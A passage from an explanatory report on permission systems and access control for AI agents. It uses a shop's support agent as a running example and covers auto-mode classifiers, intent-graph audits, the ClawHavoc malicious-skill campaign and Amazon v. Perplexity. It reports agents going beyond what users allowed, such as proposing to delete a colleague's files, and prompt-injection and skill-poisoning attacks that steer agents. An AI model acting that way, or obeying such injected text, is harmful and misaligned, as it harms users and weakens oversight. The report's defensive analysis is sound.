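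The two refusal options at the bottom of the request follow a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the manager could only click "no", the agent might reasonably respond by requesting $340.

### Whether people read the requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

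Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that it is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the source of the figure mentioned earlier, that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no to something they had read.

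The August article reports more direct evidence from an experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative to prompts. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so developers working on their own code may do better. But low stakes alone don't easily explain such a steep decline within a session.

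In a simulation by Yan, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the seven. A second group decided only on actions a model had flagged for review, and blocked 54%. The model had flagged all seven, so participants in that group had reviewed and approved the ones that went through.

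A third group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, and blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan's study can't show why they approved more than the others. Yan also stopped random assignment before recruitment ended and added the remaining people to this group alone. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, because a traveller might be glad that an assistant called the airport without being asked. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people will set firm limits when given simple rules to fill in.

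When reviewers are inattentive, fewer requests are worth making. Suppose a manager's check costs $1 in time and one large refund in 100 is wrong. If the manager catches half the wrong ones, asking pays for itself on refunds above $200, because $200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = $1. If the manager catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about $735.

### Asking less often

This example uses invented numbers to show how far the shop could cut its requests. The agent handles 40 complaints a day. For each, it reads an email, looks up an order and sends a reply, making 120 calls in total. Ten complaints also end in an ordinary refund. Another six need a replacement, so the agent books a collection, orders the new item and arranges its delivery. The owner wants a person to approve all three steps.

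| What the shop asks about | Requests per day | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Every call (120 + 10 + 18) | 148 | 49 minutes, at 20 seconds each |
| Only the replacement steps (6 × 3) | 18 | 6 minutes, at 20 seconds each |
| Each replacement as a whole | 6 | 4 minutes, at 40 seconds each |

Most of the time saved comes from sorting. Grouping saves only two more minutes, but it lets the manager see that the new item is going to the same address as the collection, which is hard to notice across three separate requests. A grouped request has to list every call with its arguments, and the manager should be able to reject any one of them. Combining six unrelated replacements into one request would encourage the manager to approve them all at once.

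Grouping confirmation requests can also delay them too long. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming everything at the end.

Sandboxing agents that write and run code removes many requests for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, because an agent confined to certain files and connections can use them without asking. A sandbox would do less for the support desk, whose refunds and replies have to take effect outside it.

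### Letting a model decide

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Users of current products often have to choose between answering constant requests and relying on a model whose judgement they can't easily inspect. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts in auto mode, which relies on a model's judgement, on every plan.

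Anthropic's auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without review, and a separate classifier model judges all other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier, and withholds tool outputs because injected instructions usually arrive in them. The classifier's fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has stopped. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach, but it has to ask a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

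On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. Together they missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

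The argument for auto mode is that people asked to approve an agent's actions often stop reading the prompts. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Many users had already given up on prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

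Anthropic's evidence on prompt injection is less useful for judging the classifier, because its models resisted most attacks on their own. None of 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with the permission checks off.

The case against letting a model approve actions is that it can't enforce a limit nobody has stated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on maintenance tasks with vague requests. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84.

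Stronger models didn't solve this. Codex's checker missed slightly more cases with a stronger model. Claude Code's checker missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

A sentence stating the scope, such as whose files the agent could delete, helped both the checkers and the agents. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool output had contained the rule that the action broke. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules, the checkers missed between 8% and 26% of out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked fewer legitimate ones. The agents improved even more, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated.

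The 89% and the 13 misses out of 24 are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were dangerous in almost any setting. Yang and colleagues used commands that were ordinary except that they affected the wrong object, on a benchmark designed to leave the scope unclear. Most bad refunds are of this second kind. A $60 refund looks the same whether or not it goes to the right customer, so the shop should leave checking the customer to its fixed rules.

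A classifier could still help the shop with harder judgements, such as whether a reply reveals too much. As with Progent, the "user's messages" it receives would have to be the shop's own instructions. A $350 refund would need the manager's approval even if the classifier approved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Checking calls against a plan and reviewing the exceptions

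*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, November 2026) describes a method that uses a model's judgement more sparingly. A model writes a plan from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads anything else. The plan is an intent graph, in which each point is a step with the tools it may use and any conditions on their arguments, and arrows show which steps must come first. Ordinary code then checks each call against the graph in a few millionths of a second.

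In one test, a user asked who else was coming to a networking event and wanted their email addresses. The plan contained only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description included an injected instruction to email an attacker, and the agent tried to obey it. Sending email wasn't in the plan, so the audit blocked the call.

Plans also leave out things that honest work needs, especially lookups. Shavit therefore sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand:

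- 44 are local reads, which look up the user's own data and send nothing out.
- 1 is an external read, fetching a web page, which can leak data through the address it requests.
- 24 write something or act on the outside world.

Local reads skip the audit because an attacker who tricks the agent into an extra lookup gains nothing until the agent writes or sends something, and the audit still checks that step. The web page tool has to stay under audit, because attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8% when Shavit exempted it from the full audit too.

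These results are from 76 tasks that Shavit kept out of development. An attack counts as successful if its first harmful call would have gone through.

| Audit | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
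| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

Only the calls that fail the audit go to a reasoning model. The model receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the failed call, but never a tool's output. It can also run small calculations, such as checking whether a recipient's name appears in the request. With the version in the last row, it cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. On the single set of plans used for this test, this review cut the share of harmless tasks with a flagged or blocked call from 27.6% to 21.1%. If a support desk handled 40 complaints a day at the same rate and sent the calls that were still flagged or blocked to a manager, the manager would be interrupted about eight times a day.

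Withholding tool outputs prevents the reasoning model from checking whether an order number came from the shop's records or from an attacker's text. The model still receives any text that the agent has copied into a call's arguments, and Shavit didn't test attacks designed to exploit that.

All these figures come from replaying recorded runs of GPT-4o, a much older model. In a live trial with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without the audit, so it had none to prevent. AgentDojo includes a simpler defence, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. With this defence, 6.5% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, and the agent completed no fewer tasks. The support agent already has a short, fixed list of tools, so it would gain less from an intent graph than a general assistant would.

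### Reusing earlier answers

If a manager has approved five refunds for the same faulty espresso machine, asking about a sixth seems wasteful. Several systems are designed to learn from such answers, but they differ in how broadly they apply them. Conleash, as Yan describes it, reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) goes further and predicts a person's choices from earlier ones. Participants in its user study were warned to be careful with every decision, so their answers were probably more thoughtful than the everyday clicks a product would learn from.

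Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, built a platform for comparing such designs. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the effort of deciding, but no assistant was best in every case. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that a rule that suited one case sometimes didn't fit a later one. Simulated users can show that a design fails when people tire, but not how quickly real managers would tire.

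Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. After the fifth approval, the shop could instead have the software propose a rule that allows refunds of up to $350 for this model of espresso machine, to the card used for the purchase, until the end of the month. The owner would decide on that proposal separately, with the five earlier refunds listed beside it.

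## How access control differs between closed and open platforms

So far the shop has controlled its own agent, tools and records, which let the owner add checks wherever they were needed. The owner has much less control when the agent installs an add-on that a stranger wrote, or when a customer's agent visits the shop's website.

### Three meanings of "open"

People call a platform open for different reasons. Its code may be open source, so anyone can read and change it. Its registration may be open, so anyone can add an agent or publish an add-on without approval. Or it may use open protocols, which are published rules that let software from different makers work together. MCP is one such protocol. Another is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) explains that A2A standardises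 how agents find and communicate with each other.

A platform can be open in one sense and closed in another. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a managed service for running agents. Agyn (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) is a platform that a company can install on its own machines. ClawHub is the public registry of add-ons for the OpenClaw agent.

| | Open-source code? | Open registration? | Open protocol or format? |
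|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore | No, apart from its policy language | No | Yes, MCP |
| Agyn, run inside one company | Yes | No | Yes, MCP |
| OpenClaw with ClawHub | Yes | Yes | Yes, the Agent Skills format |

In the comparison below, an open platform is one with open registration, because only that kind of openness affects who gets in. A company that runs Agyn can publish all of the code and still refuse all outside agents.

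| | Closed platform | Open platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits agents | The operator | Nobody in particular; anyone who follows the registration rules gets in |
| What identity proves | Which registered agent or employee sent the request, and who answers for it | Usually only that the sender controls a certain key, account or web domain |
| Who writes the policy | The operator or its customer | Each site, tool owner or user, for their own resources |
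| Where checks on actions run | At a gateway or service that the operator controls | Wherever the action arrives, if somebody has put a check there |
| Who can revoke access | The operator, for the whole platform | A registry can remove a listing and a site can block a visitor, but neither can reach every copy already installed |
| Who bears the loss | The operator or the customer, depending on their contract | Usually whoever installed the add-on or accepted the request, because the culprit may be hard to trace |

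### What closed platforms check

AWS's AgentCore puts a gateway between a company's agents and their tools. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway checks every request that passes through it against the company's rules before the tool runs. The agent connects to the gateway with an OAuth token issued under an identity system the company has chosen. A rule can test the information in that token, the tool's name and the call's arguments.

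The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS. Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that facts in the token deserve more trust than facts the model supplies. The model can't alter a customer's tier or an employee's name in the token, but it does supply the refund amount, so the rule has to limit that amount. The gateway also omits from the agent's tool list any tool that the rules would always deny, so the support agent wouldn't see a tool for changing prices.

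Cedar rules are short but easy to get slightly wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool that only a user called John may use, and only for refunds of "$500 or less". The printed rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. AWS runs automated checks for rules that contradict each other, permit everything or can never apply. This rule has none of those faults, so only somebody who knew the intended limit would notice the error.

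Cedar does not store earlier calls. AWS also supports a second language, Dogwood, whose rules can require an approval before a transfer or keep a running total within a budget. Those rules cover a single session, but the shop's $1,000 daily limit applies across all its customers' sessions, so the shop would still need a shared total with reservations. The refund tool would also have to look up the card used for the payment, unless the shop could supply it as one of the facts a rule may test.

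A company directory of agents controls access at an earlier stage, before an agent receives a token. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lists agents in the same directory as a company's employees. It entered public preview in November 2025, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026). An administrator can name a sponsor for each agent and set conditions that apply when it requests a token. This handles most of admission, but the directory doesn't monitor what the agent does with the token afterwards.

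Reviewed stores are the other common type. OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories of apps or connectors for their assistants, and outside developers submit their products for review before they are listed. Reviewers look at what a product claims to do and how it behaves at the time. But a connector generally runs on its developer's server, so the developer can change its behavior after the review. The user then depends on the assistant's requests for confirmation and on any checks by the service behind the connector.

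### Signed requests and site permission files

A shop's website is an open environment, since anyone's agent can load its pages. Visiting programs traditionally identify themselves with a line of text in each request, which any other program can copy. A shop that wants to admit one company's shopping agent and block its imitators needs better evidence of the agent's identity.

Web Bot Auth, which a working group at the IETF has been developing, provides this with signatures:

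1. The company behind the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the site the request is for, together with the time it was made and when it expires.
3. The shop's server, or a security service in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
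4. The shop applies its own rules for that company's agents, such as a limit on how many pages they may load per minute.

A valid signature identifies the company, but it doesn't show whether the company is honest or what its customer asked the agent to buy. Like a DPoP proof, the signature doesn't have to cover the request body, where an order would list its items.

Sites can also publish their wishes in a form that programs can read. The oldest such file, robots.txt, tells named crawlers which parts of a site they may fetch:

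```
User-agent: ExampleShopper
Allow: /products
Disallow: /checkout
```

The standard for these files states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". An agent can ignore them and enter the checkout unless the server blocks it. The shop could use signatures to recognise ExampleShopper and have its server refuse that agent's requests for the checkout.

Robots.txt rules apply to web addresses, which describe actions only crudely. ceLLMate's site files describe actions more precisely, but they are enforced in the agent's own browser, and an online shop can't assume that strangers' agents run ceLLMate.

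### Registration without approval on Agentverse

Agentverse, a platform from Fetch.ai, goes further than a public website by giving strangers' agents a shared place to find each other. Its registry, the Almanac, lists each agent's address, where to contact it and what it can do. Dey and Viradecha report that over 36,000 agents had registered by early 2026. They took the figure from another researcher's count because Agentverse's own search returns at most 10,000 results.

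Agents can register on the platform without anyone's approval. The platform derives each agent's address cryptographically, so other agents can verify that a message came from the holder of that address. This prevents anyone from impersonating an existing agent, but a new address has no history and gives no information about its owner.

A count of addresses is also a poor guide to how many agents are active, let alone how many people run them. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had over 770,000 registered agents, but *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) cites a study that found only about 12% of them active during the study period.

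If the shop's support agent needed a complaint translated, it could find a translation agent in the Almanac. Agentverse has a payment protocol, so the two agents could agree on a price and finish the job without anyone at the shop noticing. The registry would list where to send the text, but not whether the translator keeps a copy of the customer's address. Dey and Viradecha describe the built-in governance controls on current agent platforms, including Agentverse, as minimal. They also found that Agentverse stores secrets such as passwords per account, not per agent, so a developer who runs several agents can't rely on the platform to keep one agent's secrets from another.

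The shop would therefore have to apply its own limits that don't depend on knowing who the translator is. It could remove the customer's name and address before sending anything, cap the payment at a few dollars, and treat the translation as untrusted text.

### ClawHavoc and OpenClaw's skill registry

The best-documented failure of open registration involves agent add-ons called skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Publishing a skill on ClawHub adds it to the registry, and installing it adds it to a particular user's agent. The decision to install matters more, because the skill can then use whatever that agent can reach.

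ClawHub initially did little to screen publishers or skills. OpenClaw did not require code review for skill submissions, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that any GitHub account more than a week old could publish.

According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the security company Koi discovered the problem on 1 February 2026. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent he had been using for work. Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that Yomtov had validated each finding. Because 335 of these used nearly identical tactics, they appeared to come from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Each posed as a useful tool, such as a video summariser or a cryptocurrency tracker, and its documentation listed another program as a prerequisite.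 That program stole passwords and other data.

By 16 February the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. That number had more than doubled, but the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to 8%. Li and colleagues put the eventual number of malicious skills at 1,184. VPNCentral, a minor site, links these to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 packages.

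#### The screening that followed

OpenClaw first added a scan by VirusTotal, a service that checks files for known malware. A language model also summarised what each skill's code did. OpenClaw automatically approved skills that the model judged harmless, added warnings to those it judged suspicious, and blocked downloads of those it judged malicious. VirusTotal rescanned every active skill daily. However, the scan ran after publication, and OpenClaw called it "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain English doesn't match any virus signature.

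In June, OpenClaw moved the check to before publication and added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour. A model called ClawScan now uses the results of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of fixed rules to label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

The three scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. OpenClaw found that all three had flagged only 468 of 67,453 skills. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Those figures can't show which of the two is more accurate, because ClawScan received both scanners' results before labelling the skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a paper on the same data, concludes that a registry shouldn't allow or block a skill based on a single scanner's result.

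*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared scanners with human judgement. Two annotators reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which raised concerns that deserved human review. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of those, VirusTotal 25% and fixed rules 22%. The annotators also wanted human review for about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These figures aren't estimates of how much malware gets through, because the annotators' standard was much broader than malice and the sample came from a pool of only 276 older skills.

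Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry ClawHub between February and May and found five harmful skills that its screening had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, reports that a fake skill also stayed on another registry, skills.sh, after passing three security scans.

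#### Skills that change after approval

A scan also goes out of date when a skill changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied popular skills and added malicious code to the copies later. Daily rescans could catch such a change if the scanner recognises the new code as harmful.

Registry checks can't catch a change outside the skill's own files. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration from June in which a security firm published a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page. The skill passed every check. The firm then replaced the page, so agents with the skill received different instructions while the file in the registry stayed the same. To guard against this, the user's machine would have to restrict which addresses the agent may contact,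 or someone would have to copy the page's contents into the skill before the review.

### Whether stricter action checks can make up for weaker admission

It seems to follow that a platform which lets anyone in should check each action more strictly. The expected loss from one newcomer is roughly

*expected loss* = *p* × *ℓ*

where *p* is the chance that the newcomer is malicious and *ℓ* is what a malicious one can take before somebody stops it. In Koi's first audit, *p* was about 12% for a skill picked at random. If a reviewed store got *p* down to 0.1%, an open registry could match its expected loss only by making *ℓ* about 120 times smaller. A shop that would risk $1,000 on a skill from the store should then risk only about $8 on one from the registry.

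So the claim is right about the direction, but action checks can't always make *ℓ* that small. One of Unit 42's five skills offered advice on banks and brokers and sent users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time after installation. Fetching a product list and answering a question are normal actions, and a rule that allowed the agent to give financial advice would have allowed both.

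A skill's requests are also hard to distinguish from those of the agent that uses it. Unit 42 notes that nothing isolates a skill's logic from the agent's authority. If a skill leads the support agent to request a refund, the payment company sees a request from the support agent. The owner can't set an $8 limit for the new skill and a $200 limit for everything else unless the harness runs the skill separately with its own permissions, as AgentBound does for tool servers.

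A more basic objection is that an open platform often has no common place to run the checks. AgentCore's customer can write one rule at the gateway and apply it to every agent behind it. OpenClaw agents run on their users' own machines and, as Ruan describes them, only shared protocols connect them, with no central orchestrator. Nobody can therefore require stricter checks across the whole platform. ClawHub can refuse to list a skill, but it doesn't handle the emails an agent sends or the payments it makes after installing one.

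This objection is correct, but actions can still be checked. Every payment still goes to a payment company and every order to a shop, and each of these businesses controls its own server, so it can check a request without knowing how the agent was admitted elsewhere. However, protection on an open platform isn't uniform. It depends on how careful each shop is, and a person who runs OpenClaw at home may have nobody to write a policy.

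Users can't rely on each other to check skills either. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June had neither a star nor a comment. In 85% of the skills they could read, the text suggested at least one powerful ability, such as running commands or using the network. They argue that a registry's review of a skill and the limits on the user's machine serve different purposes, so neither can replace the other. ClawHavoc supports this. Better review would have kept out most of the ClawHavoc skills because they were so alike, and a machine that blocked unknown programs would have stopped many of the rest.

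A platform can also keep registration open while placing small limits on new accounts. If ClawHub had limited new accounts to five skills each, twelve accounts could have published 60 malicious skills instead of 1,184, and the attackers would have needed 237 accounts to reach the same total. They might have created that many, but doing so would have taken time and given moderators more to notice. The limit would also have made honest newcomers wait to publish a sixth skill.

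Vetting an agent isn't enough to make it trustworthy, since even a well-vetted agent on a closed platform reads emails from strangers. AWS advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor even though they chose it themselves.

### What closure costs

Gatekeepers make mistakes, although ClawHavoc is a good argument for having them. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in November on skills from seven datasets. The best detector used by a registry missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones.

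At those rates, a store that rejected every flagged skill would turn away many honest developers and lose a lot of useful software. If 100 skills out of 10,000 were malicious, the detector would catch 95 of them but also flag 1,762 harmless skills, so only about one flagged skill in 20 would be malicious. Real rates could differ because many of the test skills were synthetic.

Detectors often made these mistakes by flagging a sensitive operation without checking whether the skill needed it. For example, a skill that manages a calendar has to use the calendar's password. Sometimes a rule matched a harmless use of "ignore", a word common in injected instructions. Human experts also make mistakes. When Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 real skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious, they confirmed 95 and judged 34 harmless.

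Publishers therefore need a way to contest a decision. According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* page, they can request a new scan and, in some cases, appeal. Users can also report a listing. ClawHub is open to newcomers, but OpenClaw can hide listings, cancel access tokens and ban accounts. The registry's operator can also decide what outsiders see. While Xiong and Zhang were studying the registry, the public archive of its skills became inaccessible and the text of users' comments disappeared, which made independent review harder.

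Lock-in is a drawback of managed platforms that appears more slowly. Benkovich and Valkov, who are selling an alternative, rightly complain that these platforms keep an agent's settings in the vendor's own console, where a company's usual code review can't reach them. A company could take its Cedar rules elsewhere because the language is open source, but AWS's example rule names a particular AWS gateway and would need rewriting. An agent's reputation is even harder to move. Dey and Viradecha consider it unresolved whether an agent from one platform can prove its identity and record on another.

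A gatekeeper may also have a reason to keep good products out. Suppose a marketplace sells its own shopping assistant and decides which other assistants may place orders. It can refuse a competitor on security grounds, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the danger was real. Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the business would help, though they would slow urgent removals. Companies have already gone to court over such refusals.

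### Mixed cases

Most businesses will end up with a mixture of open and closed elements. AgentCore's gateway uses MCP, an open protocol, so a company can connect tools from many makers to it. The company still decides which tools to connect and which agents may call them. An outside agent that supports MCP can't use the tools without a token the gateway accepts.

Agyn is open source and has strict access controls. Each running agent gets its own certificate when it starts and loses it when it stops, and the network refuses any connection that the company hasn't permitted. Agyn gives secrets only to the containers that need them, usually those of the tool servers, and keeps them out of the one that runs the model. These controls determine which services an agent can reach, but they don't limit the size of a refund. Benkovich and Valkov list a firm spending cap among the features still missing,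 so a shop that used Agyn would have to check refund amounts in the tool server.

A company can also take add-ons from an open registry and offer them to its agents through a closed catalogue. Somebody reviews a skill and copies that exact version into the catalogue, and the company's agents can install skills only from there. Later changes on ClawHub don't reach the agents until somebody reviews the new version. The company gets updates, including security fixes, more slowly, and it still has to block unapproved network addresses in case a skill fetches instructions from elsewhere.

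The shop can divide its own website in the same way. Any agent may read the product pages, up to a traffic limit. An agent can place an order only for a customer who has signed in, and it can see only that customer's orders. If it requests a refund, the request goes through the same checks as one from the shop's own support agent, with the same $200 limit and rule about the card. With these limits in place, the shop doesn't have to decide whether to trust the company that built the agent.

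## Whether a platform may refuse a user's agent

An online shop might prefer to keep customers' agents out altogether. Suppose a customer tells the assistant in her browser to log in to her account and reorder a kettle. She is allowed to use the account and she chose the assistant, but the shop's terms forbid automated purchases. Letting the shop refuse the assistant gives it a say in which software its customers use, while making it accept the assistant means any customer can bring in software that the shop has never examined.

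Amazon has been fighting in court to keep out an AI assistant that acts for users in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity won the most important ruling so far, which prevents Amazon, for now, from using anti-hacking law to keep Comet out. The ruling doesn't oblige any website to admit an agent, and Amazon can still try to block the assistant or forbid it in its terms.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

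According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon told Perplexity before suing that agents must act openly in its store and that Comet was not allowed there. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October. According to the legal technology company HaystackID, Perplexity answered with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

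Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 in a federal court in California. It alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and identified itself to the site as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems while the case continued. It also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Chesney found the customers' permission insufficient without Amazon's own. She followed a 2016 decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, about a rival social network that used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent.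 According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the appeals court held in that case that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if the platform's users have agreed to it.

Eight days later, Law360 reported, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the injunction. On 4 August three of its judges unanimously vacated it. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

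On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, this time relying on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that "its own servers contradicted", as Constantin (2026) puts it in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The case is back in the lower court, and no judge has made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke any law.

### Why the court held that the user accesses Amazon

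To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers, and that it did so without authorisation. The appeals court stopped at access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the judges broke down what happens when a customer asks the assistant to find a product:

1. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and, like any browser, fetches pages from Amazon.
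2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out what to do next and send an instruction back.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction on the page, and the browser contacts Amazon if necessary.

Amazon's servers exchange messages only with the customer's computer. Amazon argued that Perplexity was still the one accessing its site, because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. The judges disagreed, holding that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help and that the assistant can't be the one accessing it, because the law covers access by a person. However advanced the assistant is, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

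Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The comparison understates what the assistant does, since Safari doesn't choose which product to buy. But the court was asking who had entered Amazon's computers, and the entry works the same way in both cases.

The judges also considered that, if Perplexity had broken the CFAA, a customer who told its assistant to shop on Amazon might have been guilty of helping. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. HaystackID reports that the court also found Amazon's evidence of harm abstract, and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the alleged security risks.

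#### What the ruling leaves open

The judges limited their decision to the two computer-crime laws and the evidence before them. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether a developer could be liable for its agent on other grounds. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

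The result could also be different for agents that don't run on the user's computer. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer, so websites receive requests from the developer's machines. The court declined to decide whether Perplexity could, under different facts, control its assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit.

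From an access-control standpoint, this is an odd place to draw the line, because the same model could make the same purchase for the same customer from either machine, with much the same risk to Amazon. The outcome also depends on technical details. If new evidence showed Perplexity's servers contacting Amazon directly, the August reasoning would not cover those contacts.

### Arguments for a right to delegate

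Wu would replace the court's test with the question of whom the agent was acting for. An agent carrying out its user's task would be presumed to share the user's right to enter, but only as far as the task requires. The developer would lose this protection if it used the session for its own purposes, such as copying prices from the user's account into a product database that it sells.

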